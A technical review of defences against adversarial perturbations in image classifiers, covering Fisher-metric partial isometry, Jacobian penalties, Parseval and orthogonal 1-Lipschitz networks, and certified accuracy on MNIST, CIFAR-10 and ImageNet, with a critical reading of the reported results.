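
For each image, a classifier produces a list of class probabilities. The Fisher information metric gives the length of a small change in this list. If the probability of each class i changes from p_i to p_i + d_i, the squared length is the sum of d_i²/p_i over the classes. Dividing by p_i gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. With two classes, going from 50% to 50.1% has a length of 0.002, while going from 99% to 99.1% has a length of about 0.01.

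Shi-Garrier and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this metric. For small changes, half the squared length is approximately the relative entropy, which measures how much two distributions differ and is closely tied to the cross-entropy loss. By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher metric is also the only one, up to scale, that stays the same when a statistician summarises data without losing information about the distribution. Both reasons concern how well one can distinguish two distributions from data, and neither shows that the metric suits a classifier, which outputs only its most probable class.

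The Fisher–Rao distance between two lists of probabilities is the length of the shortest path between them under this metric. Replacing each probability p_i with 2√p_i places every list on a sphere of radius 2, where the distance is the length of an arc:

d(p, q) = 2·arccos(Σ √(p_i·q_i)).

Suppose a two-class network gives its answer a probability of 0.9. The decision boundary is at 0.5, so the distance to it is 2·arccos((√0.9 + √0.1)·√0.5), or 0.927.

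### From a safe ball to a partial isometry

The derivation starts from an exact guarantee and then simplifies it until a training algorithm can use it.

1. Let δ be the Fisher–Rao distance from the network's prediction at an image x to the nearest prediction with a different top class. A changed image keeps its class if its prediction stays less than δ away.
2. A small step v in the image changes the probabilities by Jv, where J is their Jacobian. The squared Fisher length of this change is vᵀJᵀGJv, where G is the matrix of the Fisher metric. JᵀGJ is the pullback of the metric: it measures a step in the image by how far the step moves the prediction.
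3. Adding up these lengths along paths gives a new distance between images. If every image in the l2 ball of radius ε around x is less than δ from x by this distance, the network gives the same answer throughout the ball.
4. Computing path lengths is too expensive, so Shi-Garrier and colleagues use only the Jacobian at x. They require vᵀJᵀGJv ≤ (δ²/ε²)·vᵀv for every v. In other words, no stretch factor from pixel distance to Fisher distance may exceed δ/ε.
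5. They then replace "at most" with "equal to" in the directions that affect the prediction. With c classes, there are c − 1 such directions, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

For the network with 90% confidence and a ball of radius 1.5, step 4 allows a stretch of at most 0.927/1.5, or 0.62, and step 5 requires exactly that amount. On MNIST, with ten digits and 784 pixels, step 5 sets nine stretch factors to the same value and leaves the other 775 at zero. This makes the Jacobian a partial isometry, apart from the common scale δ/ε.

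Only the fifth step turns a limit on stretching into a requirement of isometry, and its justification is weak. Shi-Garrier and colleagues treat a network being on the verge of violating the limit as equivalent to all its nonzero stretch factors being equal to δ/ε. But a network is already on the verge when one factor reaches δ/ε, even if the other eight are much smaller. They add that the stronger condition made networks more robust in their experiments, but give no figures for this comparison.

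To turn the condition into a penalty, they write G as PᵀP, so that PJ is the Jacobian with its outputs measured in Fisher distance. The training loss is then

cross-entropy + λ · (1/(c − 1)²) · ‖PJJᵀPᵀ − (δ²/ε²)·I‖,

where I is the identity matrix, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A formula gives P directly from the probabilities, and backpropagation gives J.

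The penalty is two-sided, but it acts much more strongly against stretching than against shrinking. With two classes, the matrix PJJᵀPᵀ is a single number, the squared stretch factor. In the example, its target is 0.62², or 0.38. Doubling the stretch to 1.24 gives a penalty of 1.15, while halving it gives 0.29. Even a network whose output did not depend on the image would have a penalty of only 0.38.

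### Why the condition fails inside the ball

Shi-Garrier and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the condition on the full ball with one on the Jacobian at its centre removes the guarantee, unless δ is small enough. The gap between the two conditions is large even for the simplest classifier. If the difference between the two logits changes at a constant rate as the image moves towards the decision boundary, the Fisher stretch factor is that rate multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class. The multiplier rises from 0.3 at 90% confidence to 0.5 at the boundary, so the prediction moves faster as the image approaches the boundary.

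The table shows how far away the boundary is if such a classifier meets the condition exactly, with an intended safe radius of 1.5.

| Confidence at the image | Fisher–Rao distance to the boundary | Required stretch | Rate of change of the logit difference | Actual distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 1.48 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.62 | 2.06 | 1.07 |
| 99% | 1.37 | 0.91 | 9.18 | 0.50 |
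| 99.9% | 1.51 | 1.01 | 31.80 | 0.22 |

The boundary is always inside the ball that the condition is meant to protect, and it gets closer to the input as confidence rises. At 99% confidence, an attacker needs a change only a third as long as the intended radius. The guarantee would hold if the stretch stayed at or below δ/ε throughout the ball, but training computes the penalty only at the training images.

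Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, had already designed an attack that uses how the pullback metric changes inside the ball. An earlier attack takes a single step in the direction the metric at the image stretches most. Theirs takes a shorter step in that direction, then a second step that accounts for the metric's curvature. On MNIST, it fooled the network more often than the one-step attack at every attack size they tried. The worst direction at the centre of a ball may therefore not be the worst further out.

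The training target has another problem when there are more than two classes. Shi-Garrier and colleagues replace δ with an upper bound, the distance to the point where all classes are equally likely. This bound is exact for two classes. But if a ten-class network gives one digit a probability of 0.9 and another almost all of the remaining 0.1, the boundary between them is 0.93 away, while the equal-probability point is 2.32 away. The penalty's target stretch is then 2.5 times as large as the condition allows. A safe approximation would need a lower bound on δ, because an upper bound weakens the condition.

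### Results on MNIST

Shi-Garrier and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with an l2 radius of 5.6, the smallest that contains the whole l-infinity ball of radius 0.2. This radius is very large for MNIST, where images of different digits can be only about 7 apart. The balls around two such images overlap, so no classifier can classify every point in both correctly.

The main test used AutoAttack and averaged the results over ten runs. The article's table lists an l2 radius of 0.15 and an l-infinity radius of 1.5, but these are the wrong way round. An l-infinity change of 1.5 could turn any image into any other, so no classifier could keep 95% accuracy. The first author's thesis, Shi-Garrier (2024), *Contributions à la Robustesse de l'Apprentissage Machine*, gives the same accuracies with the radii the other way round:

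| MNIST accuracy | No attack | AutoAttack, l2 radius 1.5 | AutoAttack, l-infinity radius 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.01% | 35.70% | 10.38% |
| Partial isometry | 96.51% | 43.38% | 22.15% |
| Distillation | 98.81% | 35.35% | 9.63% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.95% | 38.74% | 13.30% |
| Fisher information penalty | 98.84% | 1.68% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 98.98% | 73.34% | 95.43% |

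Distillation trains a network to reproduce another network's probabilities. The two penalties shrink the Jacobian or its Fisher version without setting a lower target.

The gains from partial isometry are more credible than those of defences tested only with FGSM, because AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients. But they are modest, at about 8 points in the l2 norm and 12 in the l-infinity norm, and the method lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points. Adversarial training did much better in both norms while losing almost no ordinary accuracy. It did better in the l2 norm even though partial isometry was designed for that norm and the adversarially trained network learned from l-infinity attacks.

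The accuracy is also far below the theoretical guarantee. If the networks in this test had the same training radius of 5.6 and met the exact condition in step 3 at every test image they classified correctly, a change of length 1.5 would not lower their accuracy. In the test, fewer than half of those images were still classified correctly after a change of that length.

### The claim about large perturbations

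According to the article's abstract, partial isometry is more robust than adversarial training against large perturbations. This claim comes from a separate MNIST test that used PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 in the l-infinity norm. The test included only the images that each network had classified correctly. Accuracy on these images fell to 50% at a radius of 0.2 for the baseline, 0.325 for adversarial training and 0.4 for partial isometry.

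The AutoAttack results make this ranking hard to believe. Robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains all the changes in a smaller one. AutoAttack reduced the partial isometry networks to 22% at 0.15, so 50% at 0.4 under PGD suggests that PGD missed many adversarial examples. The networks in the two tests may have been trained differently, since the one in the PGD test had an ordinary accuracy of 94.0% instead of 96.5%. But the baseline shows the same mismatch, with 50% at 0.2 under PGD and only 10% at 0.15 under AutoAttack.

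The step size also limits the attack, since forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, and only if every step goes in the same direction. At radii near or above 0.4, PGD therefore explores little of the outer part of the ball. The adversarially trained network was trained only on attacks of up to 0.2. Its sharp drop above 0.3 shows that robustness at one radius may not extend to much larger ones, but it doesn't show that adversarial training fails at large radii in general. Supporting the claim would require an AutoAttack test at 0.4 on all three networks.

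### Transferred attacks on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Shi-Garrier and colleagues started with DenseNet121, a much larger network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further with each defence. The attacker could use the training data and the network's design, but not its weights. The researchers ran PGD on an undefended DenseNet121, then tested each defended network on the resulting images. The table gives l-infinity radii in brightness levels out of 255.

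| CIFAR-10 accuracy | No attack | 4 brightness levels | 8 brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.93% | 2.49% | 0.47% |
| Partial isometry | 76.86% | 40.17% | 39.68% |
| Distillation | 84.96% | 7.54% | 3.35% |
| Jacobian penalty | 86.17% | 8.56% | 3.66% |
| Fisher information penalty | 89.98% | 9.74% | 4.05% |
| Adversarial training | 80.78% | 68.82% | 66.61% |

Doubling the radius lowered partial isometry's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The success rate of an attack that found the worst change in each ball would normally rise much more. Most likely, the attack was aimed at a different network. Once a change has fooled the defended networks that share the undefended network's weakness, enlarging it in the same direction may have little effect on the others. Adversarial training's accuracy of 66.61% is probably also too high, because Athalye and his co-authors measured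 47% when they attacked a PGD-trained network directly.

The 30-point lead over the other penalties has the same weakness. Images made for one network fool another more easily when the two are similar. Partial isometry lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points, so its network probably differed more from the undefended one than the others did. Some of its lead could have come from this difference rather than from being harder to attack directly. Neither the article nor the thesis reports a direct attack on the CIFAR-10 networks.

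Partial isometry has the lowest ordinary accuracy in both tables, which doesn't fit the article's conclusion that the method brings robustness "without harming the accuracy". On MNIST, training took almost six times as long as for the baseline, but less time than adversarial training.

### When confidence passes for robustness

In the MNIST test, the Fisher information penalty made the network much easier to attack than an undefended one. It penalises large Fisher stretch factors but sets no target for them. It may have failed because a network can reduce these factors by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary.

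In the two-class network with 90% confidence and a boundary 1.07 away, multiplying both logits by five raises the confidence to 99.998%. The largest eigenvalue of the pullback metric (the square of the largest stretch factor) falls from 0.38 to 0.0018. By this measure the network looks about 200 times less sensitive, but the boundary is still 1.07 away. The partial isometry penalty would discourage this rescaling because it also penalises stretch factors that are too small. This supports putting a lower limit on the stretch factor, but only because the Fisher metric shrinks as confidence rises, a problem that a measure based on the margin doesn't have.

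Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose using the same eigenvalue to assess robustness without running an attack. They interpret a small value at a confident prediction as a sign of stability, but the example above shows that this is unsafe. They also bound the eigenvalue by the squared spectral norm of the logit Jacobian times the largest value of p(1 − p) among the classes. This bound is too low by a factor of 2 for the two-class network when its logits move by equal and opposite amounts. Their bound for the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, includes the missing factor.

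Their measurements on CIFAR-10 agree only partly with the results of attacks. They used 500 images and two attacks, a 20-step PGD attack and CW, which searches for a small change to the input that alters the model's answer.

| Network | Average largest eigenvalue | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
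| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 has the smallest eigenvalue and was the hardest to attack. But by eigenvalue, ViT-B-16 should be slightly more robust than ResNet18, and both attacks fooled it more often. The eigenvalue is an even worse guide to robustness across data sets. A ResNet18 had an average eigenvalue of 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, yet CW succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet ones. Zhang and colleagues present the measure as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks, and these results don't support relying on it alone.

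### Penalties that only shrink the Jacobian

Penalising the Jacobian of the logits avoids the problem with confidence, provided that the margin doesn't shrink along with the Jacobian. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, applied such a penalty in a second phase of training, after the network had learned to classify. They added the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian to the cross-entropy loss. This penalty is lowest when the logits don't depend on the image at all, and only the cross-entropy keeps the network from becoming constant.

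They show that, to first order, the smallest change that can fool a network is at least m/(√2·‖J‖), where m is the margin and ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. This replaces the margin certificate's Lipschitz constant for the whole ball with the Jacobian norm at one point, so it is an estimate and not a guarantee. For the two-class network with 90% confidence, if the logits move by equal and opposite amounts, the estimate is 1.07, which is exactly right. The Fisher condition implied a safe radius of 1.5.

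Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured the Jacobian on MNIST, both at the original images and at copies altered by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the estimated nearest decision boundary.

| Training | Average Jacobian norm, original images | Average Jacobian norm, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |
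| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 |

Adversarial training left the norm unchanged at the original images but almost eliminated its rise towards the attacked ones, an effect that measuring only at the original images would not have shown. The Jacobian penalty reduced the norm in both places, but it was still about 75% higher at the attacked images than at the originals. This supports the concern about partial isometry, since controlling the Jacobian at the centre of a ball doesn't keep it constant further out.

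Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, reduced the computation needed for the penalty. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every class. They instead multiply the logits by a random unit vector and compute the gradient of the result. The average squared length of this gradient, times the number of classes, equals the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. One random vector per image worked almost as well as the exact calculation, and training on MNIST took only about 1.3 times the usual computation.

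With this penalty, the average Jacobian norm on MNIST fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while ordinary accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 98.9% without it. An ordinary network therefore stretches its inputs far more than it needs to for classification. The fall in the norm doesn't prove a thirtyfold gain in robustness, because the margins may have shrunk too. But in the example slices of input space that Hoffman and colleagues plotted, the decision boundaries did move further from the image.

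The mathematical link between the Jacobian and attacks also supports only making the Jacobian smaller. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, start from the fact that an l2 change of length ε raises the loss, to first order, by at most ε·Λ·‖J‖, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the logits (at most √2 for cross-entropy). Since no number x exceeds (1 + x²)/2, the rise is at most ε/2 + ε·Λ²·‖J‖²/2, and minimising this bound means penalising the squared Jacobian norm. For l-infinity attacks, the corresponding penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. Both bounds get smaller as the Jacobian shrinks, so neither is a reason to keep any stretch factor above a minimum.

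The evidence that partial isometry works better than plain shrinking therefore comes from the MNIST table. Partial isometry beat the Jacobian penalty by about 5 points against l2 attacks and 9 against l-infinity attacks, but it lost 2.4 points more ordinary accuracy. Shi-Garrier and colleagues don't show how robust the Jacobian penalty becomes when it is strong enough to lower ordinary accuracy by the same amount, so the advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than from making the stretch factors equal.

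## Networks built from layers that cannot stretch distances

If no layer of a network can stretch a distance, the network as a whole can't either. Limiting every layer therefore protects the whole of each input ball, whereas penalising the Jacobian at the training images leaves the rest of the ball unprotected. A layer that can't stretch distances is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers whose layers roughly met this condition. Later networks meet it exactly, so the margin certificate gives a proven safe radius for each of their answers.

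### Parseval networks

Most layers multiply their input by a weight matrix and then apply a simple function such as ReLU to each number in the result. ReLU never stretches a distance, so only the matrix can. Cisse and colleagues trained their networks in the usual way, but after each training step they moved every weight matrix W slightly closer to one whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other:

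W ← (1 + β)·W − β·W·Wᵀ·W.

The update changes each stretch factor s of the matrix to s + β·s·(1 − s²), which lowers factors above 1 and raises those between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, β was 0.0003, so one update would turn a factor of 2 into 1.998. These small changes accumulate over about 390 updates in each pass through the 50,000 training images. If ordinary training didn't counteract them, a small deviation from 1 would shrink by almost two-thirds in a little over four passes.

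The update works against shrinking as well as stretching, but the reason is practical. Finding the largest stretch factor of a general matrix at every training step would take too long, whereas if the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the largest factor is automatically 1.

The theory behind the method needs only the upper limit. For an attack of length ε, Cisse and colleagues show that

average loss under the worst attack ≤ ordinary average loss + λ·Λ·ε,

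where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network and λ that of the loss, at most √2 for cross-entropy in the l2 norm. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.14, an attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.2.

Residual connections and convolutions can also stretch distances. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which can double a distance even if the block itself stretches nothing, so Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average. A convolution applies one small filter at every position, so it uses each pixel several times. A filter three pixels wide on a single row uses each pixel three times, which can lengthen distances by a factor of √3, so the method divides the result by √3.

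This correction prevents stretching but doesn't make the convolution an isometry. For example, a filter with three weights of 1/√3 has length 1, as required. After the division, each weight is 1/3, so the filter averages three neighbouring pixels. It leaves a uniform row unchanged but turns the repeating pattern 1, −½, −½ into zeros.

The bound also applies only loosely to the trained networks. Their layers' stretch factors were close to 1 but not exactly 1, and 28 layers that each stretch distances by 5% could together stretch them almost fourfold. Cisse and colleagues used only weight decay on the final layer, a penalty on large weights that doesn't fix the layer's Lipschitz constant at any particular value.

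### Gains against a one-step attack

The main experiments used wide residual networks and FGSM. The table gives accuracy under adversarial perturbations whose l2 norm is about 1/100 or 1/45 of the image's l2 norm.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | 1/100 | 1/45 | CIFAR-100, no attack | 1/100 | 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
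| Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| Adversarial | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| Parseval and adversarial | 96.08% | 86.89% | 84.53% | 80.19% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

Parseval training improved accuracy under attack by up to 11 points, and ordinary accuracy also rose slightly. Cisse and colleagues recommended combining it with adversarial training against larger attacks. But against the larger attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the combination was 12 points less accurate than adversarial training alone and slightly less accurate than Parseval training alone.

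Both the tests and the adversarial training used only one-step attacks, so the results could easily reflect gradient masking. Cisse and colleagues reported neither an iterated attack nor a certified radius.

Cisse and colleagues' measurements of hidden layers are more informative about isometry. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected Parseval network was about as robust to FGSM as one with adversarial training. For each layer, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in its outputs. In the third layer, this was 81.9% of the available dimensions for the Parseval network and 0.4% for the adversarially trained one. Two networks can therefore be similarly robust to the same attack even if their data occupy very different shares of the available dimensions.

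### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

A 1-Lipschitz network still needs large margins, and it won't have them if it shrinks every distance. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) traced part of this problem to ReLU. Training passes a gradient backwards through the network, and no 1-Lipschitz layer can lengthen it. ReLU shortens it by removing the component for every unit with a negative input. If the components are equal and each layer removes half of them, 1/32 of the gradient's length remains after ten layers. The scores then change very slowly as the image changes, so the margins are small, but the certificate still has to allow for a slope of 1.

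The absolute value function |x| illustrates the loss of slope in a tiny network. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which preserves distances. ReLU keeps the positive number and sets the other to zero. The final layer can add the two with weights of 1/√2 each without stretching distances, so the output is |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

Anil and colleagues prove that no choice of weights avoids this. They consider networks in which every weight matrix is 1-Lipschitz and the activation function is 1-Lipschitz, acts on each unit separately and never decreases. If such a network has a single output whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. They saw the same conflict in training, where most units in tightly constrained ReLU networks stayed positive, so the networks lost much of their ability to represent non-linear functions.

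Their solution is GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the numbers in each. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector and, during backpropagation, the length of the gradient. In the tiny network, MaxMin turns the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). A final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then gives exactly |x|.

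MaxMin preserves the length of every small step, except where two numbers in a group are equal, but it isn't an isometry because it sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (2, 1). It folds the plane along the line where the two numbers are equal. Anil and colleagues show that, with enough units, networks built from GroupSort and 1-Lipschitz matrices can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired.

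They also give a reason to keep stretch factors from falling below 1. If a network's single output has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace all its weight matrices with matrices whose stretch factors are all 1, without changing what the network computes. Restricting the search to such matrices therefore loses none of these functions. This doesn't make the complete network an isometry, because a network with one output preserves distances along only one direction at each point and is insensitive to small steps at right angles to it.

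Anil and colleagues obtained such matrices with an older iterative method, Björck orthonormalisation. In its simplest form, each round changes a stretch factor s to s·(1.5 − 0.5·s²), so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four rounds. The Parseval update is the same formula with a much smaller step, which would turn 0.5 into 0.5001. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds whenever the network processed a batch, and at least 15 at the end of training to make the limit hold closely.

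### Making a convolution orthogonal

A square matrix whose stretch factors are all 1 is orthogonal, meaning it rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance. A convolution is also a matrix, and on a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels it has 65,536 rows and as many columns. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe how Trockman and Kolter (2021) avoided working with the full matrix.

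1. Treat the image as if its opposite edges were joined, and apply a Fourier transform to each channel. This rewrites the channel as a sum of wave patterns and preserves distances, apart from a fixed scale.
2. A convolution never mixes different wave patterns. It takes the 64 channel values for one pattern and multiplies them by a 64 by 64 matrix, so there are 1,024 small matrices instead of one huge one.
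3. Make each small matrix orthogonal with the Cayley transform, W = (I − V)·(I + V)⁻¹. Here V is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. Since the Fourier transform produces complex numbers, the swap also takes complex conjugates.
4. Multiply the channel values for each pattern by its own W, and transform the result back into an image.

As a small example of the third step, if V has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), the Cayley transform gives a matrix W with the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Every skew-symmetric V produces an orthogonal W, so training can adjust V freely.

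Researchers have proposed several alternatives. Lai and colleagues compare the main ones and add their own, the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer.

| Layer | Construction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − V)(I + V)⁻¹, with V skew-symmetric | a matrix inverse for every wave pattern |
| SOC | the exponential of a skew-symmetric V | a shortened series can let the layer stretch distances |
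| LOT | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)·V | slow iterations that can lose orthogonality |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | a single layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix |
| AOL, CPL and SLL | rescaled so that they never stretch distances | can shrink distances |

SOC's drawback matters because a certificate is valid only if the limit holds. The exponential is an infinite series, so a program has to stop after a few terms. If the exponential of V turns the plane by one radian, the first three terms give a matrix that stretches distances by a factor of 1.118, and 15 such layers could stretch them more than fivefold. SOC uses a longer series with a much smaller error, but Lai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Béthune and others that found its layers may still exceed the limit. They saw a related failure in LOT, whose iterations produced non-orthogonal matrices from some starting weights even with 64-bit arithmetic.

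Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, got rid of the convolution altogether. They prove that a convolution on one channel preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. For a filter with three weights a, b and c on a long row of pixels, preserving distances requires

a² + b² + c² = 1, a·b + b·c = 0 and a·c = 0.

The last equation makes a or c zero, and the second then leaves only one non-zero weight. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. It can't blur an image or detect an edge, since both erase some patterns. Orthogonal convolutions with many channels are less restricted because they also mix the channels.

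LipNeXt uses shifts directly. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at each pixel, the network shifts some channels by one pixel, and further orthogonal matrices mix the channels again. The network then takes the absolute value of some channels, which folds the space much as MaxMin does. Near the end, it combines each channel's values at all positions into a single number, their l2 length. This step never stretches distances, but it discards nearly all information about position.

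Hu and colleagues also train the orthogonal matrices differently, multiplying each one at every step by the exponential of a tiny skew-symmetric matrix. The program approximates this exponential with the first three terms of its series. When the skew-symmetric matrix is small enough, the approximation changes distances by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors build up over many steps, so the program restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the training data.

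### From weights to a certified radius

A network with two inputs and two classes shows how the parts fit together. Its first weight matrix is the rotation from the Cayley example, MaxMin follows, and its second matrix has the rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For the input (1, 0.5):

1. The first layer gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.
2. MaxMin puts the larger number first, which gives (1.1, 0.2).
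3. The second layer gives the class scores 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.0 and −0.6 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.5.
4. The margin is 1.5. No part of the network can stretch a distance, so L = 1 and the certified radius is 1.5/√2, or 1.06.

The nearest input where the two scores are equal is (0, 0), at a distance of 1.12, so the certificate covers about 95% of the true safe distance. Multiplying the layers' limits gives loose bounds for ordinary networks but not here, because the product is 1 however many layers the network has.

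### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, which requires a margin of at least 0.2. The radius is small enough that an attacker could change only one number in the image by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 by about two-thirds of a level. Hu and colleagues list results for their own networks and earlier ones. "Extra data" means additional training images from an image generator.

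| Network | Weights | Extra data | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | no | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| BRONet, with BRO layers | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
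| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

The largest network's robust accuracy at 36/255 must lie between 81.7% and 92.7%. Parseval networks reached 96% ordinary accuracy, higher than any network in the table, without extra data. Their constraints were only approximate, which probably left them much freer to stretch distances relative to their margins.

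Making each layer exactly orthogonal seems to matter little. Lai and colleagues tested seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant in networks with 59 to 83 million weights, all trained with extra data. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO scored highest, but a method that only estimates and penalises each layer's largest stretch factor reached 78.1%. SLL, which can shrink distances, did slightly better than the exactly orthogonal LOT. These results give little evidence that preserving distances helps more than limiting how much they stretch. However, they don't cleanly separate the two ideas, because layers such as SLL become nearly orthogonal during training, according to Hu and colleagues.

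### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

On ImageNet, certified accuracy is much lower. The earlier network LiResNet limits stretching with a penalty, and LiResNet++ is an improved version.

| Network | Weights | Extra data | No attack | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
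| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads earlier work by 3 points at this radius. It leads BRONet with extra data by only half a point, though it is about 23 times as large. LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On the same hardware, its billion-weight version took 8.9 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 10.5 for BRONet, which has to perform Fourier transforms.

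The same radius is also a weaker guarantee on larger images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet, consists of 150,528 numbers, so an l2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of less than a tenth of a brightness level in each. An l2 radius of 1 allows about two-thirds of a level, which is the closest match to the CIFAR-10 test. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for this radius, and the largest had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

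### Why adversarial training isn't directly comparable

Mądry's adversarial training reached 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of about eight brightness levels, which allows l2 changes of up to about 1.7. This is 12 times the smaller l2 radius in the certified tests, 36/255, and four times the larger one, 108/255. A network with a certified accuracy of 80% at 36/255 could still fail on most images under the larger attack.

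Robustness within the l-infinity ball also does not imply robustness within the l2 ball. Changing a single number by 36 levels stays within the l2 ball but far exceeds the l-infinity limit of eight levels, so robustness within that limit does not guarantee robustness to this change. The certified figures are also lower limits on robust accuracy, while the 47% is an upper limit.

### Capacity, loss and data

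Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have limited capacity, so they can't achieve large margins on all their training images. The proof that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function doesn't contradict this, because it allows as many units as necessary. Size matters in practice, though width helped more than depth when Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

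The training loss affects which images get large margins. Suppose a ten-class network scores the correct class 0.2 above nine rivals with equal scores. Its answer is certified at 36/255, but the cross-entropy loss is still high because the correct class has a probability of only 12%, barely above chance. Training therefore keeps widening margins even on images that are already safe. Multiplying all the scores by 20 before computing the loss raises the probability to 86%. At a margin of 0.5 it is over 99.9%, so training stops widening the margin. Training without the multiplier favours large certified radii, while adding it lets training concentrate on images that the network still gets wrong.

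An earlier remedy subtracted a multiple of the margin from the loss. Lai and colleagues found that this term can dominate training and makes the gradient jump abruptly. Their replacement, the logit annealing loss, is designed to gradually reduce the pressure for a larger margin and to increase the margin for most images.

On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy depended heavily on the radius used in training. To prepare a network for a given radius, Hu and colleagues trained it for radii up to 1.5 times as large. The LipNeXt design with two billion weights had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% when they trained it for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when they trained it for a radius of 1. The network could represent the more accurate classifier in both cases, so the loss of 16 points came from training for the larger radius.

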